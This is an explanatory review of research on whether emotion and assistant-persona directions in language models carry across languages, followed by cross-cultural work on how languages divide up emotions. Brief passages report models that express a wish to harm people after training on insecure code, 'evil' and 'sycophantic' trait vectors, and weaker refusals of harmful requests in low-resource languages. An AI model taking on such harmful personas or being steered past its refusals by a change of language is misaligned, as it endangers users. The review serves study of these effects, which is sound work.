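# Whether emotion and persona representations in language models vary across languages and cultures

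## Emotion features, personas and what English-centric can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in them that represent concepts such as topics, emotions and character traits. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found one for the helpful character that chatbots play by default. Both groups worked in English. People also talk to these models in Hindi, Chinese and Swahili, and it is unclear how far the same patterns operate in those languages, or whether a list of English emotion words is the right starting point.

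### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction, or vector, is a line through this space along which some concept gets stronger or weaker.

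The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a clear version for character traits. To find a direction for "evil", they prompt a model to write about a malicious character and then about a harmless one. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and they throw out the answers that fail. Then they average the activations in each pile and subtract:

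v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two piles have in common, leaving the trait plus anything else that differs between them. For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues instead take the average over stories about one emotion and subtract the average over all the emotions. They found that unrelated properties of the text still affected the result, so they also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

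To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To compute the cosine, we multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths. The result is 1 when the directions are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even 0.3 is a real resemblance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors from very early in a model's training. Their cosine with the final vectors was only about 0.3, but they still pushed the finished model towards the trait.

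The highest cosine to expect between two languages is also below 1, because each direction is estimated from a sample of texts. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the assistant direction twice in English and twice in Swahili. The cosine between the two runs was 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili. A cosine between languages is evidence of a difference only if it falls below these figures.

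A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing the concept beforehand. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the name can still depend on the language of those texts and of the researchers.

All of these methods find correlations. Steering tests whether a direction causes anything: the researcher adds it to the activations while the model writes and looks at what changes. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use,

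h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

where h is the activation, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c sets the strength. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give a simple case: take the activation for "love", subtract the one for "hate", add the difference, and the text should contain more love.

### A toy example with two numbers

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's mean activation in its default state minus its mean activation while fully playing other roles (they tried 275 roles, from bard to consultant). With made-up values:

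| | Default state | Role-playing mean | Axis (default − role-playing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Second language | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

The cosine between the two axes is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8.

An obvious worry is that activations for Hindi text differ from those for English text just because the text is in Hindi. Could that alone lower the cosine? It could not, if the difference is a fixed offset o that the language adds to every state:

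(default + o) − (role-playing + o) = default − role-playing

For instance, adding (−1, −1) to both English states gives (2, 0) and (0, −1). The axis is still (2, 1), so its cosine with the original axis is exactly 1. The offset also cancels in emotion vectors, provided the researcher subtracts the average over emotions in the same language. It remains if they subtract an English average from Hindi activations.

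Offsets of roughly this kind exist. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* that languages occupy similar regions of the space once each language's mean is subtracted, and that shifting activations from one mean to another was enough to make a model predict words in the other language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) isolates the offset by taking each language's mean activation over translations of the same texts and removing the content the translations share. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests such methods in 32 languages. Adding the difference between language means to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an average of 84.5 out of 100 for answering in the target language and staying on topic, against 67.7 for an English instruction to reply in that language. But Swahili scored only 49.8 and Tibetan 8.5, so a single offset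 seems to describe some languages much less well than others.

So a low cosine must have some other cause. In the toy example, the default state moved by (−1, 1) between the languages while the role-playing mean did not change. In a real model, a low cosine could arise because the assistant character differs between the languages, but it could also come from a poor translation of the prompts, a different set of role-playing answers passing the filter, or noise.

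An offset can distort one measurement, namely how far along the English axis a state lies. The English default (3, 1) projects onto the English axis at 7/√5, about 3.1, while the shifted default (2, 0) projects at 4/√5, about 1.8. Measured this way, the second language's default lies further from the assistant end, even though the two languages have identical axes in this example.

### Where the assistant persona comes from

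Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that the assistant's turns become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The resulting character is the assistant persona.

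In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a hypothesis about how pretraining and post-training fit together. Predicting what people write requires some representation of who is writing, so pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them. Pretraining yields a probability distribution over possible assistants, and each post-training example shifts that distribution toward characters who would give the example's answer to its input. This would explain some odd results. For example, models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, even saying that the United States had 38 states.

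Several experiments support the part about pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and those vectors still steered the fully post-trained version. When Lu and colleagues fed the same role-playing answers to the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions along which characters varied were nearly identical. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained ones. The content of the pretraining text also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened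 the effects of such documents without erasing them.

In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the account explains results only after the fact. Training on insecure code makes models express a wish to harm people, supposedly because malicious characters write insecure code. The reader pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the opposite result would have seemed just as natural. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked egregious rather than careless, and that the opposite result with the bird names would be very hard to explain. The reader partly granted the point about the birds. The reader's request for predictions made in advance still seems fair.

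Post-training leaves a distribution over assistants rather than a single one. Marks and colleagues say the assistant need not be one coherent persona in every context, because information in the conversation narrows the distribution further. That information includes the language of the conversation. Swahili web text describes different people from English web text, and probably contains different and fewer descriptions of AI. If most post-training dialogues are in English, the evidence they provide about who the assistant is may also count for less when the user writes in Swahili.

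Yoo and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that the assistant directions of 30 languages had cosines with the English one ranging from 0.378 to 0.911. They could not test it because they had no access to the training data. The hypothesis also allows such differences but does not require them. A network could equally well have learned that the assistant is one character who speaks many languages, which would also be consistent with the persona selection model.

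A language's resource level is the amount of text it contributes to training data. Yoo and colleagues estimate it from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Languages above 1% are high-resource (Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian), those from 0.1% to 1% are medium (Hindi, Arabic, Korean), and those below 0.1% are low (Swahili, Tamil, Burmese). These levels have little to do with the number of speakers, as Hindi's place in the middle tier shows. They also only approximate the data a given developer used. A Chinese company's model, for example, was probably trained on more Chinese than the Common Crawl share suggests. Labels near the boundaries can also be inconsistent. Yoo and colleagues list Bengali as medium in one place and as low for their jailbreak tests.

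### Four senses of "English-centric"

Researchers call both models and methods English-centric, and they mean at least four different things by it:

- **(a) Labels.** The emotion categories are English words.
- **(b) Extraction text.** The text used to compute a direction is English.
- **(c) Processing.** The model's inner states are closest to English, even when it reads and writes another language.
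- **(d) Training.** Training shaped the model's behaviour mainly in English.

Senses (a) and (b) describe what researchers did, while (c) and (d) describe the model, so a study can be English-centric in the first two senses without showing whether the model is English-centric in the other two.

Sofroniew and colleagues' work is English-centric in sense (a) because they started with 171 English words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and computed a vector for each. Translating the list into Hindi would not help much, since the categories would still be English. Better evidence would come from starting with another language's emotion vocabulary, computing vectors for its words, and checking whether they contain anything that a combination of the English vectors misses.

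Sense (b) is easier to test. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and extracted the vectors from them. *CLaS-Bench* describes most interpretability work as developed and evaluated only in English, and Yoo and colleagues add that researchers generally assume the resulting directions carry over to other languages. To test this assumption, one can repeat the extraction in another language, compare the cosine between the two directions with the cosine between repeated runs in a single language, and steer with both directions to see which works better. The steering step matters because directions with a low cosine can still have the same effect, as the early trait vectors showed.

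The evidence on sense (c) is disputed. Schut and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its middle layers to see which words they would produce. When models wrote Mandarin, English equivalents appeared in the middle layers for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model with much broader language coverage. But in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several probes to the same inner states and found that the results depended on the probe. The raw logit lens gave English the most weight, while a probe based on where the activations lie in space favoured the language of the task. The logit-lens percentages are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

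Schut and colleagues also found, without relying on the lens, that topic vectors computed from English text steered non-English output better than vectors computed from the output language. This result is harder to dismiss, though English vectors might work better simply because models handle English text best, which makes the estimates cleaner. Bayazit and colleagues ran no steering tests and studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the two studies together do not settle the question.

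The most direct evidence for sense (d) would be a breakdown by language of the data in each training phase, which outside researchers mostly lack. The language mix does leave traces in the model. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that language directions matched token identity 16.43% of the time in models with about 20% Chinese training data, against 3.90% in models with more than 80% English. Because post-training data is often less multilingual than pretraining data, Bayazit and colleagues expected post-training to pull inner states towards English. They found little systematic shift, so a model could well be English-centric in sense (d) without becoming more so in sense (c).

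The languages used at each stage of post-training may matter more than each language's overall share of the data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the "evil" and "sycophantic" traits in OLMo-3 were suppressed mostly in one stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If those pairs are nearly all in English, the suppression might be weaker in other languages. Testing this would require a controlled experiment in which researchers train a behaviour in one language and measure it in others.

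## How a model handles the same sentence in different languages

A sentence whose meaning barely changes in translation is a useful starting point for testing whether a model's inner states are closest to English whatever language it writes (sense (c) above). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese, and traced how the model arrived at "big", "grand" and "大".

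### The circuit for "small" and "big"

Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder. It uses features to reproduce what the model's layers compute, rather than to reconstruct a single activation, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. They draw these effects as a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted word and remove the weak links.

The graphs for the three languages are similar. At the word "small" (or "petit", or "小"), features for small size become active. At the end of the prompt, features for oppositeness become active, and the two sets together activate features for largeness. Other features detect the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and these determine which word for "large" the model outputs.

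The shared part of the circuit contained 27 features, and 20 of them were active in all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs, so a feature could be active in every language without having much influence on the answer in each.

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
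| Oppositeness | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat features from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language features from another language | The word for "large" in the new language |

The first two rows are the most informative, because features taken from English prompts worked in French and Chinese. For the synonym swap, however, the researchers raised the synonym features to six times their normal strength, and the output changed at about four times normal strength in every language. The features can therefore produce this change in all three languages, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what they do at ordinary strength. The oppositeness features also seem to work partly by changing which earlier words the model attends to, a crucial step that the graphs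 do not show.

### Overlap in ordinary text

One antonym is a narrow case. Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they computed

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If 60 features are active in the English paragraph, 60 in the French one and 40 in both, the overlap is 40 out of 80 distinct features, or 0.5. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

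Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more widely. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, with the largest increase between languages that use different scripts, such as English and Chinese. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high as in the smaller model. These figures may be somewhat high for everyday use, because a translation by Claude probably follows the original more closely than what a French or Chinese author would write on the same topic.

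Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap between English and French grew with the length of the sample. Stray activations accumulating in longer texts could have caused this, so they compared only the first and last sentences of translated paragraphs, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. This pattern is consistent with a model building a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and stray activations would not produce it. The result is preliminary, but if it holds, experiments on single words or short fragments will understate how much a model shares between languages.

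### Do models "think in English"?

The current debate goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who studied Meta's Llama-2. English made up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%. They read its middle layers with the logit lens. The output step multiplies an activation h by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

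p = softmax(U h)

The step that turns a model's final activations into words can also be applied to its middle layers, because activations have the same length at every layer. When Llama-2 translated the French "fleur" into the Chinese "花", decoding its middle layers this way gave the English "flower". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave nearly random tokens on such translations. The English word was more probable than the Chinese one in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten.

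Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They rejected the explanation that the model translates into English, processes the text in English and translates back, because most of each middle-layer activation pointed in directions that the output step ignores.

A toy example shows how a concept can read out as English without being English. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how much it is about flowers. The second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the output step ignores the third. The model has seen far more English, so its output vector for "flower" has a stronger flower component than the one for "花". Take the activation h = (3, 0, 5):

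| Token | Output vector | Score (vector · h) |
|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, 1, 0) | 6 |
| 花 | (1, −1, 0) | 3 |

Between these two tokens, softmax gives "flower" a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e³), about 0.95. But the activation's second number is 0, so it is neutral between the languages, and its largest number has no effect on the readout. The lens can only return tokens, so it returns the one most strongly linked to the concept.

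The readout also depends on the training data. Bayazit and colleagues found that English was a strong competitor in Llama-2's translations between other languages, a weaker one in Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared the general model Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens earlier, while in the adapted models Japanese tokens had high probability from the early layers onward.

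The tuned lens, a refinement of this method, is first trained to map each layer's activations to the final layer's, and it shows much less English. But as Wendler and colleagues pointed out, a lens trained to predict the final Chinese word would hide any intermediate step through English. The raw lens can also mislead, by making English seem more prominent than it is.

Schut and colleagues defend the stronger claim that models make their decisions about meaning in an English-centred space. They found the detour through English mainly for content words. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "le" and "du" did not. Their main argument is that English vectors steered better than those from other languages, as described in the previous section, whereas truly universal concepts should let vectors from every language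 steer equally well. But the English vectors may simply be cleaner estimates.

In another experiment, they mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages, so the mixing mainly changed the language of the answer. This fits the idea that the two languages share a concept. The answer was usually in English, which suggests a bias in the choice of output language.

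### Separating concept from language by patching

Activation patching avoids the lens. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and look at how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2 7B on two prompts, one translating "book" from German into Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time:

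| Layer | Most likely output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, in Chinese (no change) |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book, in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. The model must therefore determine the output language before the concept, at least at this position in the prompt.

This leaves open whether the concept itself is independent of language. Perhaps the model holds a German version of "book" and translates it directly into Italian. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word over several languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, then the average over k languages is

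z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot use. They averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model translated the concept better than it did with an activation from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages brought no such gain. The result held in several other models, including the broadly multilingual Aya-23.

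None of the averaged prompts had English as the input or output language, so the model does not need English text to reach the shared concept. English could still have shaped that concept during training. The model might use a slightly English concept of "book" for every language, and patching cannot rule this out.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) moved from single words to sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied an activation from an unrelated sentence.

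In Gemma-3-4B, activations from runs that translated into English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whether they came from the matching sentence or an unrelated one. The matching sentence began to help more only at layer 17. The difference was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with the matching passage rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with an unrelated passage stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. In two other models, the output language also switched before the matching text began to help more, although the changes were more gradual in Llama-3.1-8B.

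The signal for English output contains almost no information about the sentence's content, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model first puts that content into English. Qian and Scherrer call the signal a default. But the prompts they copied from had asked for English, so it could also be an ordinary language instruction that models resolve early when the language is familiar. Closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish separated only around layer 24, and even there a patch rarely changed the output from one to the other.

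Whether a model determines the language or the concept first may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues found that the language came first, even for Chinese and Italian, but they cite parallel work on recalling facts that found the reverse order.

Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position that fits most of these results, describing a multilingual representation "in which English is the default output". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" connect more strongly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. For other languages, the model relies more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The patching and swap experiments support this view better than the view that the model thinks in English. The experiments do not test whether English has influenced the content of the shared concepts, which matters much more for emotions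 than for objects such as books and lemons.

### Languages with less training data

Most of the evidence so far concerns languages with plenty of text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites transcoder work in which the shared space formed even though English did not dominate the training data. The training mix still affects the space. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training grew.

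Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) found in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* that a model can have a similar representation for languages with little data but activate it less strongly. They took the English phrases that most activated each feature of Gemma-2-2B and machine-translated them into nine languages. Cosine similarity between the English and translated activations stayed above about 0.7 in most layers, even for Marathi and Malayalam. But activation in medium- and low-resource languages was 26.27% lower at layer 6, and 19.89% lower at layer 25, than in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Spanish. The model's accuracy on school science questions fell from 53.67% in English to 26.16% in Marathi, about what guessing would achieve.

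Translation errors could inflate this gap, because translation software makes more mistakes in Malayalam than in Spanish, and a mistranslated phrase should activate the original feature less. The phrases' short length could also inflate it, since Jermyn and Gurnee found the least sharing in phrases of only a few words. When Sin and colleagues trained the model to bring its activations closer to the English ones, activation for Malayalam rose by 87.69% at one layer, but the Malayalam score on the science questions rose by only 1.44 points. Weak activation therefore looks more like a symptom of poor understanding than its main cause.

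A model can share concepts across languages and still represent which language its input is in. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, trained classifiers to identify the input language from the activations of six models, using English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. Accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points between the embedding layer, where each token enters as a fixed vector, and the first layer after it. In five of the six models, a simple linear classifier did about as well as a small neural network. Language information is thus easy to decode almost from the start. However, this does not show that the models use the information at that point, and the study covered only well-resourced languages.

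### Steering metaphors and idioms across languages

"Small" has an equivalent in nearly every language. Figurative speech is harder to compare and closer to emotion, because its conventions differ between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. Each direction was the mean activation on figurative examples minus the mean on literal image captions in the same language. They asked four models to continue a plain caption, added a direction from another language, and had a separate model judge the output.

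Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6. In one example, a direction computed from Spanish idioms made a model describe a boy playing baseball, in English, as having "grinned from ear to ear". The direction made the model more likely to use an idiom, and it used an English one rather than carrying over a Spanish expression. Some figures of speech transferred much better than others, with metaphor gaining 17.2 percentage points on average and sarcasm only 1.0.

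Liu and colleagues also split each language's direction into a shared part and a remainder. The average of the other languages' directions steered the model at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 pairings of model and language. When they removed the component along that average, the remainder steered worse than the full direction in all 24. This resembles Dumas and colleagues' result with averaged concepts, except that these directions represent a way of speaking.

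In Qwen3-8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. Part of this difference arises because the average for Bengali directions excludes Bengali text, which is the hardest to steer. But even when asked directly for figurative Bengali, the model produced it only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for another model, Ministral. Qwen3-8B seems to recognise figures of speech in Bengali better than it can produce them. A failure to steer in a low-resource language is therefore not good evidence that the model lacks the direction.

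Liu and colleagues built their directions by comparing figurative examples with image captions, which also differ from them in genre and register. Directions averaged from other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one. Part of what transfers may therefore be a general shift away from the style of captions, although gains remained when they used other literal texts for the comparison. The range of languages is also narrow, since five of the six are Indo-European.

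### Predictions for emotion and persona directions

If models represent sadness across languages the way they represent "large", a sadness direction computed from English stories should also steer Hindi text. An average over several languages might steer Hindi better than a direction computed from Hindi alone. Directions from different languages should match most closely in the middle layers, in larger models, and in passages long enough to establish a mood. In low-resource languages, the direction should be similar but the activation along it should be weaker, so a threshold set on English text could be too high to detect sadness in Malayalam.

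We can predict very little from these experiments about emotion words that have no English equivalent. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts, and they name the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods, as a case they did not study. Wendler and colleagues suggested that future work look at the emotional value of concepts in different languages and at colexification, where one word covers two concepts. A model might use the same direction for sadness in twenty languages and still blur a distinction that one of them makes but English does not.

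The assistant persona is harder to predict. Translation preserves the meaning of a request, which the shared features represent, but the assistant's character depends on training, which may differ from language to language. The patching experiments provide little evidence about this, because most of them used base models, which have no assistant persona. Yoo and colleagues' comparison of assistant directions suggests that the persona is only partly shared. A refusal depends on both the meaning of the request and the assistant's trained behaviour, so a model could recognise a harmful request in Swahili and still be less likely to refuse it.

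## How human languages divide up emotions

A list of 171 English emotion words can work for Hindi or Persian only if speakers of those languages divide up emotions in roughly the same way. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of how languages do this. It found that the emotions that share a word vary greatly across 2,474 languages, but pleasant and unpleasant emotions rarely share one. Both findings bear on an older dispute about whether categories such as anger and sadness are universal among humans or products of particular cultures.

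### The dispute over basic emotions

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, evolved in all humans, and that each has its own facial expression. On this view, different languages mostly have different names for the same emotions. In a 1971 study, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea short stories about emotional situations and asked them to pick the matching photograph of a face. They picked the matching face at rates similar to North Americans. But Jackson and colleagues point out that later field studies in small-scale societies found considerably more variation, and that studies that force people to choose from fixed options tend to find more agreement than studies that do not.

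Parkinson's *Cross-Cultural Calibration of Words and Emotions* describes how Ekman's group chose their first list of basic emotions. They kept a word if viewers consistently chose it for the expected photograph. They kept "surprise", though some psychologists doubt that it is an emotion. They dropped "shame" and "contempt" because viewers did not match them to the available photographs reliably enough. The list therefore depended partly on English words and on one set of photographs.

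Anthropologists who learned local languages found emotion categories that fit English poorly. The best-known case is Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll of about 430 people when Catherine Lutz worked there. Lutz reports in *Situation Based Emotion Frames and the Cultural Construction of Emotions* that the islanders had no single word for emotion and defined their emotion words by situations. They explained *song*, roughly "justified anger", with cases such as hearing false gossip about oneself, or a pig eating food one has just made. Americans in an earlier study defined anger mainly by bodily signs, and 72% ticked "my blood pressure goes up".

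*Song* also covers less than "anger" does. People typically feel it when somebody has broken a rule or violated a shared value, even if nobody suffers. Having to obey a valid but frustrating rule produces a different state, *ngush*. English speakers might call either one anger.

Another Ifaluk word, *fago*, combines emotions that English separates. The University of Geneva's *Emotions of the World, a World of Emotions* describes it as "sad love", a compassion mixed with love and sadness that people feel when a loved one suffers, typically someone weaker or lower in rank. A researcher who tried to build *fago* by adding the English concepts of love, compassion and sadness would probably leave out the difference in rank.

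In *Tahitians* (1973), Robert Levy reported that the Tahitians he interviewed had many words for anger but no clear word for sadness. People who had suffered a loss said they felt heavy or tired, and often attributed this to illness or a spirit. Levy called sadness among Tahitians "hypocognized", meaning that their culture provided few concepts for it.

In a 1992 article summarised in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Ifaluk*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that happiness, fear and anger are "cultural artifacts of the English language", just as *song* is an artifact of Ifaluk. On this view, describing all human emotion in terms of anger is as inappropriate as describing it in terms of *song*. She proposes instead defining every emotion word with a small set of simple concepts, such as "feel", "want", "good" and "bad", that supposedly exist in every language.

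Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives a psychological reason why emotion categories might differ. In this theory, the body supplies sensations that vary in pleasantness and arousal. The brain interprets them in context, using concepts learned from the surrounding culture, and this interpretation is the emotion. Instances of anger need not share a bodily pattern, because they are grouped by a shared concept. James Russell holds a milder view and compares emotions to constellations, in which the stars are real but people learn from their culture which ones to connect. He thinks the concept changes how people perceive their state, while Barrett thinks it helps produce a distinct emotion.

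Parkinson raises a good objection to Barrett. If only the word "anger" unites instances of anger, how did people come to apply it to them? Barrett could answer that the instances serve related goals, such as getting past an obstacle. But then the goals seem to unite them more than the word does.

### Measuring meaning by shared words

To measure meaning across thousands of languages, Jackson and colleagues used colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of English "funny", which means both "humorous" and "odd". Persian *ænduh* covers grief and regret, while *dard*, in a dialect of Dargwa (a language of Dagestan), covers grief and anxiety. Speakers often see concepts that share a word as similar, so Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

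The researchers took their data from CLICS, a database built from word lists, which covers 2,439 concepts, including 24 emotion concepts. For each of 20 language families, they built a network of emotions. The more languages in the family used one word for two emotions, the stronger the link between them. The researchers then estimated how closely the emotions were connected using a random walk, which moves from emotion to emotion along the links. They used an algorithm to divide each network into clusters of emotions with stronger links to each other than to the rest.

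To see how the comparison between families works, suppose two invented languages have three words each for six emotions:

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | grief, regret | anxiety, fear | joy, love |
| Language B | grief, anxiety | regret, fear | joy, love |

Six emotions make 15 possible pairs. Each language merges three pairs, and they have only one in common, joy and love. If the two groupings were unrelated, we would expect 3 × 3 / 15 = 0.6 common pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

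ARI = (common pairs − expected) / (average merged pairs − expected) = (1 − 0.6) / (3 − 0.6) ≈ 0.17

An index of 1 means identical groupings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

The same six emotions can also be grouped only by whether they are pleasant. Neither language uses one word for both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, so both fit the same two groups, {joy, love} and {grief, regret, anxiety, fear}. The index for this coarser grouping is 1, which means the languages match completely on valence, even though their specific categories hardly match at all.

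The index can make networks with few links look more different than they are, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a third language with a separate word for each of the six emotions would score 0 against both A and B, even though it differs from them only in making finer distinctions.

### What varied and what did not

The index averaged 0.09, barely above chance, across all 190 pairs of the twenty families. To guard against the problem of sparse networks, the researchers also looked only at pairs that agreed more than chance would predict (57 pairs, judging from the statistics they report). The average for these pairs was still only 0.22.

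Emotions were related differently across language families. Anxiety was close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Anger was linked to envy in Nakh-Daghestanian languages, and to hate, "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian ones.

Language families that are geographically closer had more similar networks. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.26 for all pairs and −0.29 for the restricted set. This fits the idea that people pick up emotion concepts from ancestors and neighbours, but distance accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation (the square of the correlations).

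To look for common structure, the researchers had 200 people online rate the emotion concepts on six dimensions. They then used the ratings to predict which cluster each emotion belonged to, and removed one dimension at a time to see how much worse the predictions fitted:

| Dimension removed | Average loss of fit (AIC) |
|---|---|
| Valence | 323.50 |
| Arousal | 208.76 |
| Approach or avoidance | 35.82 |
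| Certainty | 30.26 |
| Dominance | 26.18 |
| Sociality | 7.41 |

Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families for which the analysis worked. Arousal, which the paper calls "activation", was the best in the other six.

The study's design may have widened the large gap between these two dimensions and the rest. The analysis measured how well each dimension separated the emotion clusters from five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "indifferent". Nearly any emotion is more pleasant or unpleasant than "ordinary", and many are more intense. The analysis also used the same 200 people's ratings for every language family, which assumes that pity, for example, is about equally pleasant everywhere. One of the study's examples casts doubt on this assumption, since some Austronesian languages use the same word for pity and love.

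### Criticism and a partial replication

Majid's commentary published with the study, *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, raises two problems with the data. Linguists know the emotion vocabulary of most small languages mainly from word lists, often collected by asking speakers to translate words from a regional lingua franca. Linguists who work in the same region may also share habits of translation, which could make neighbouring languages look more alike than they are and would weaken the result about geography.

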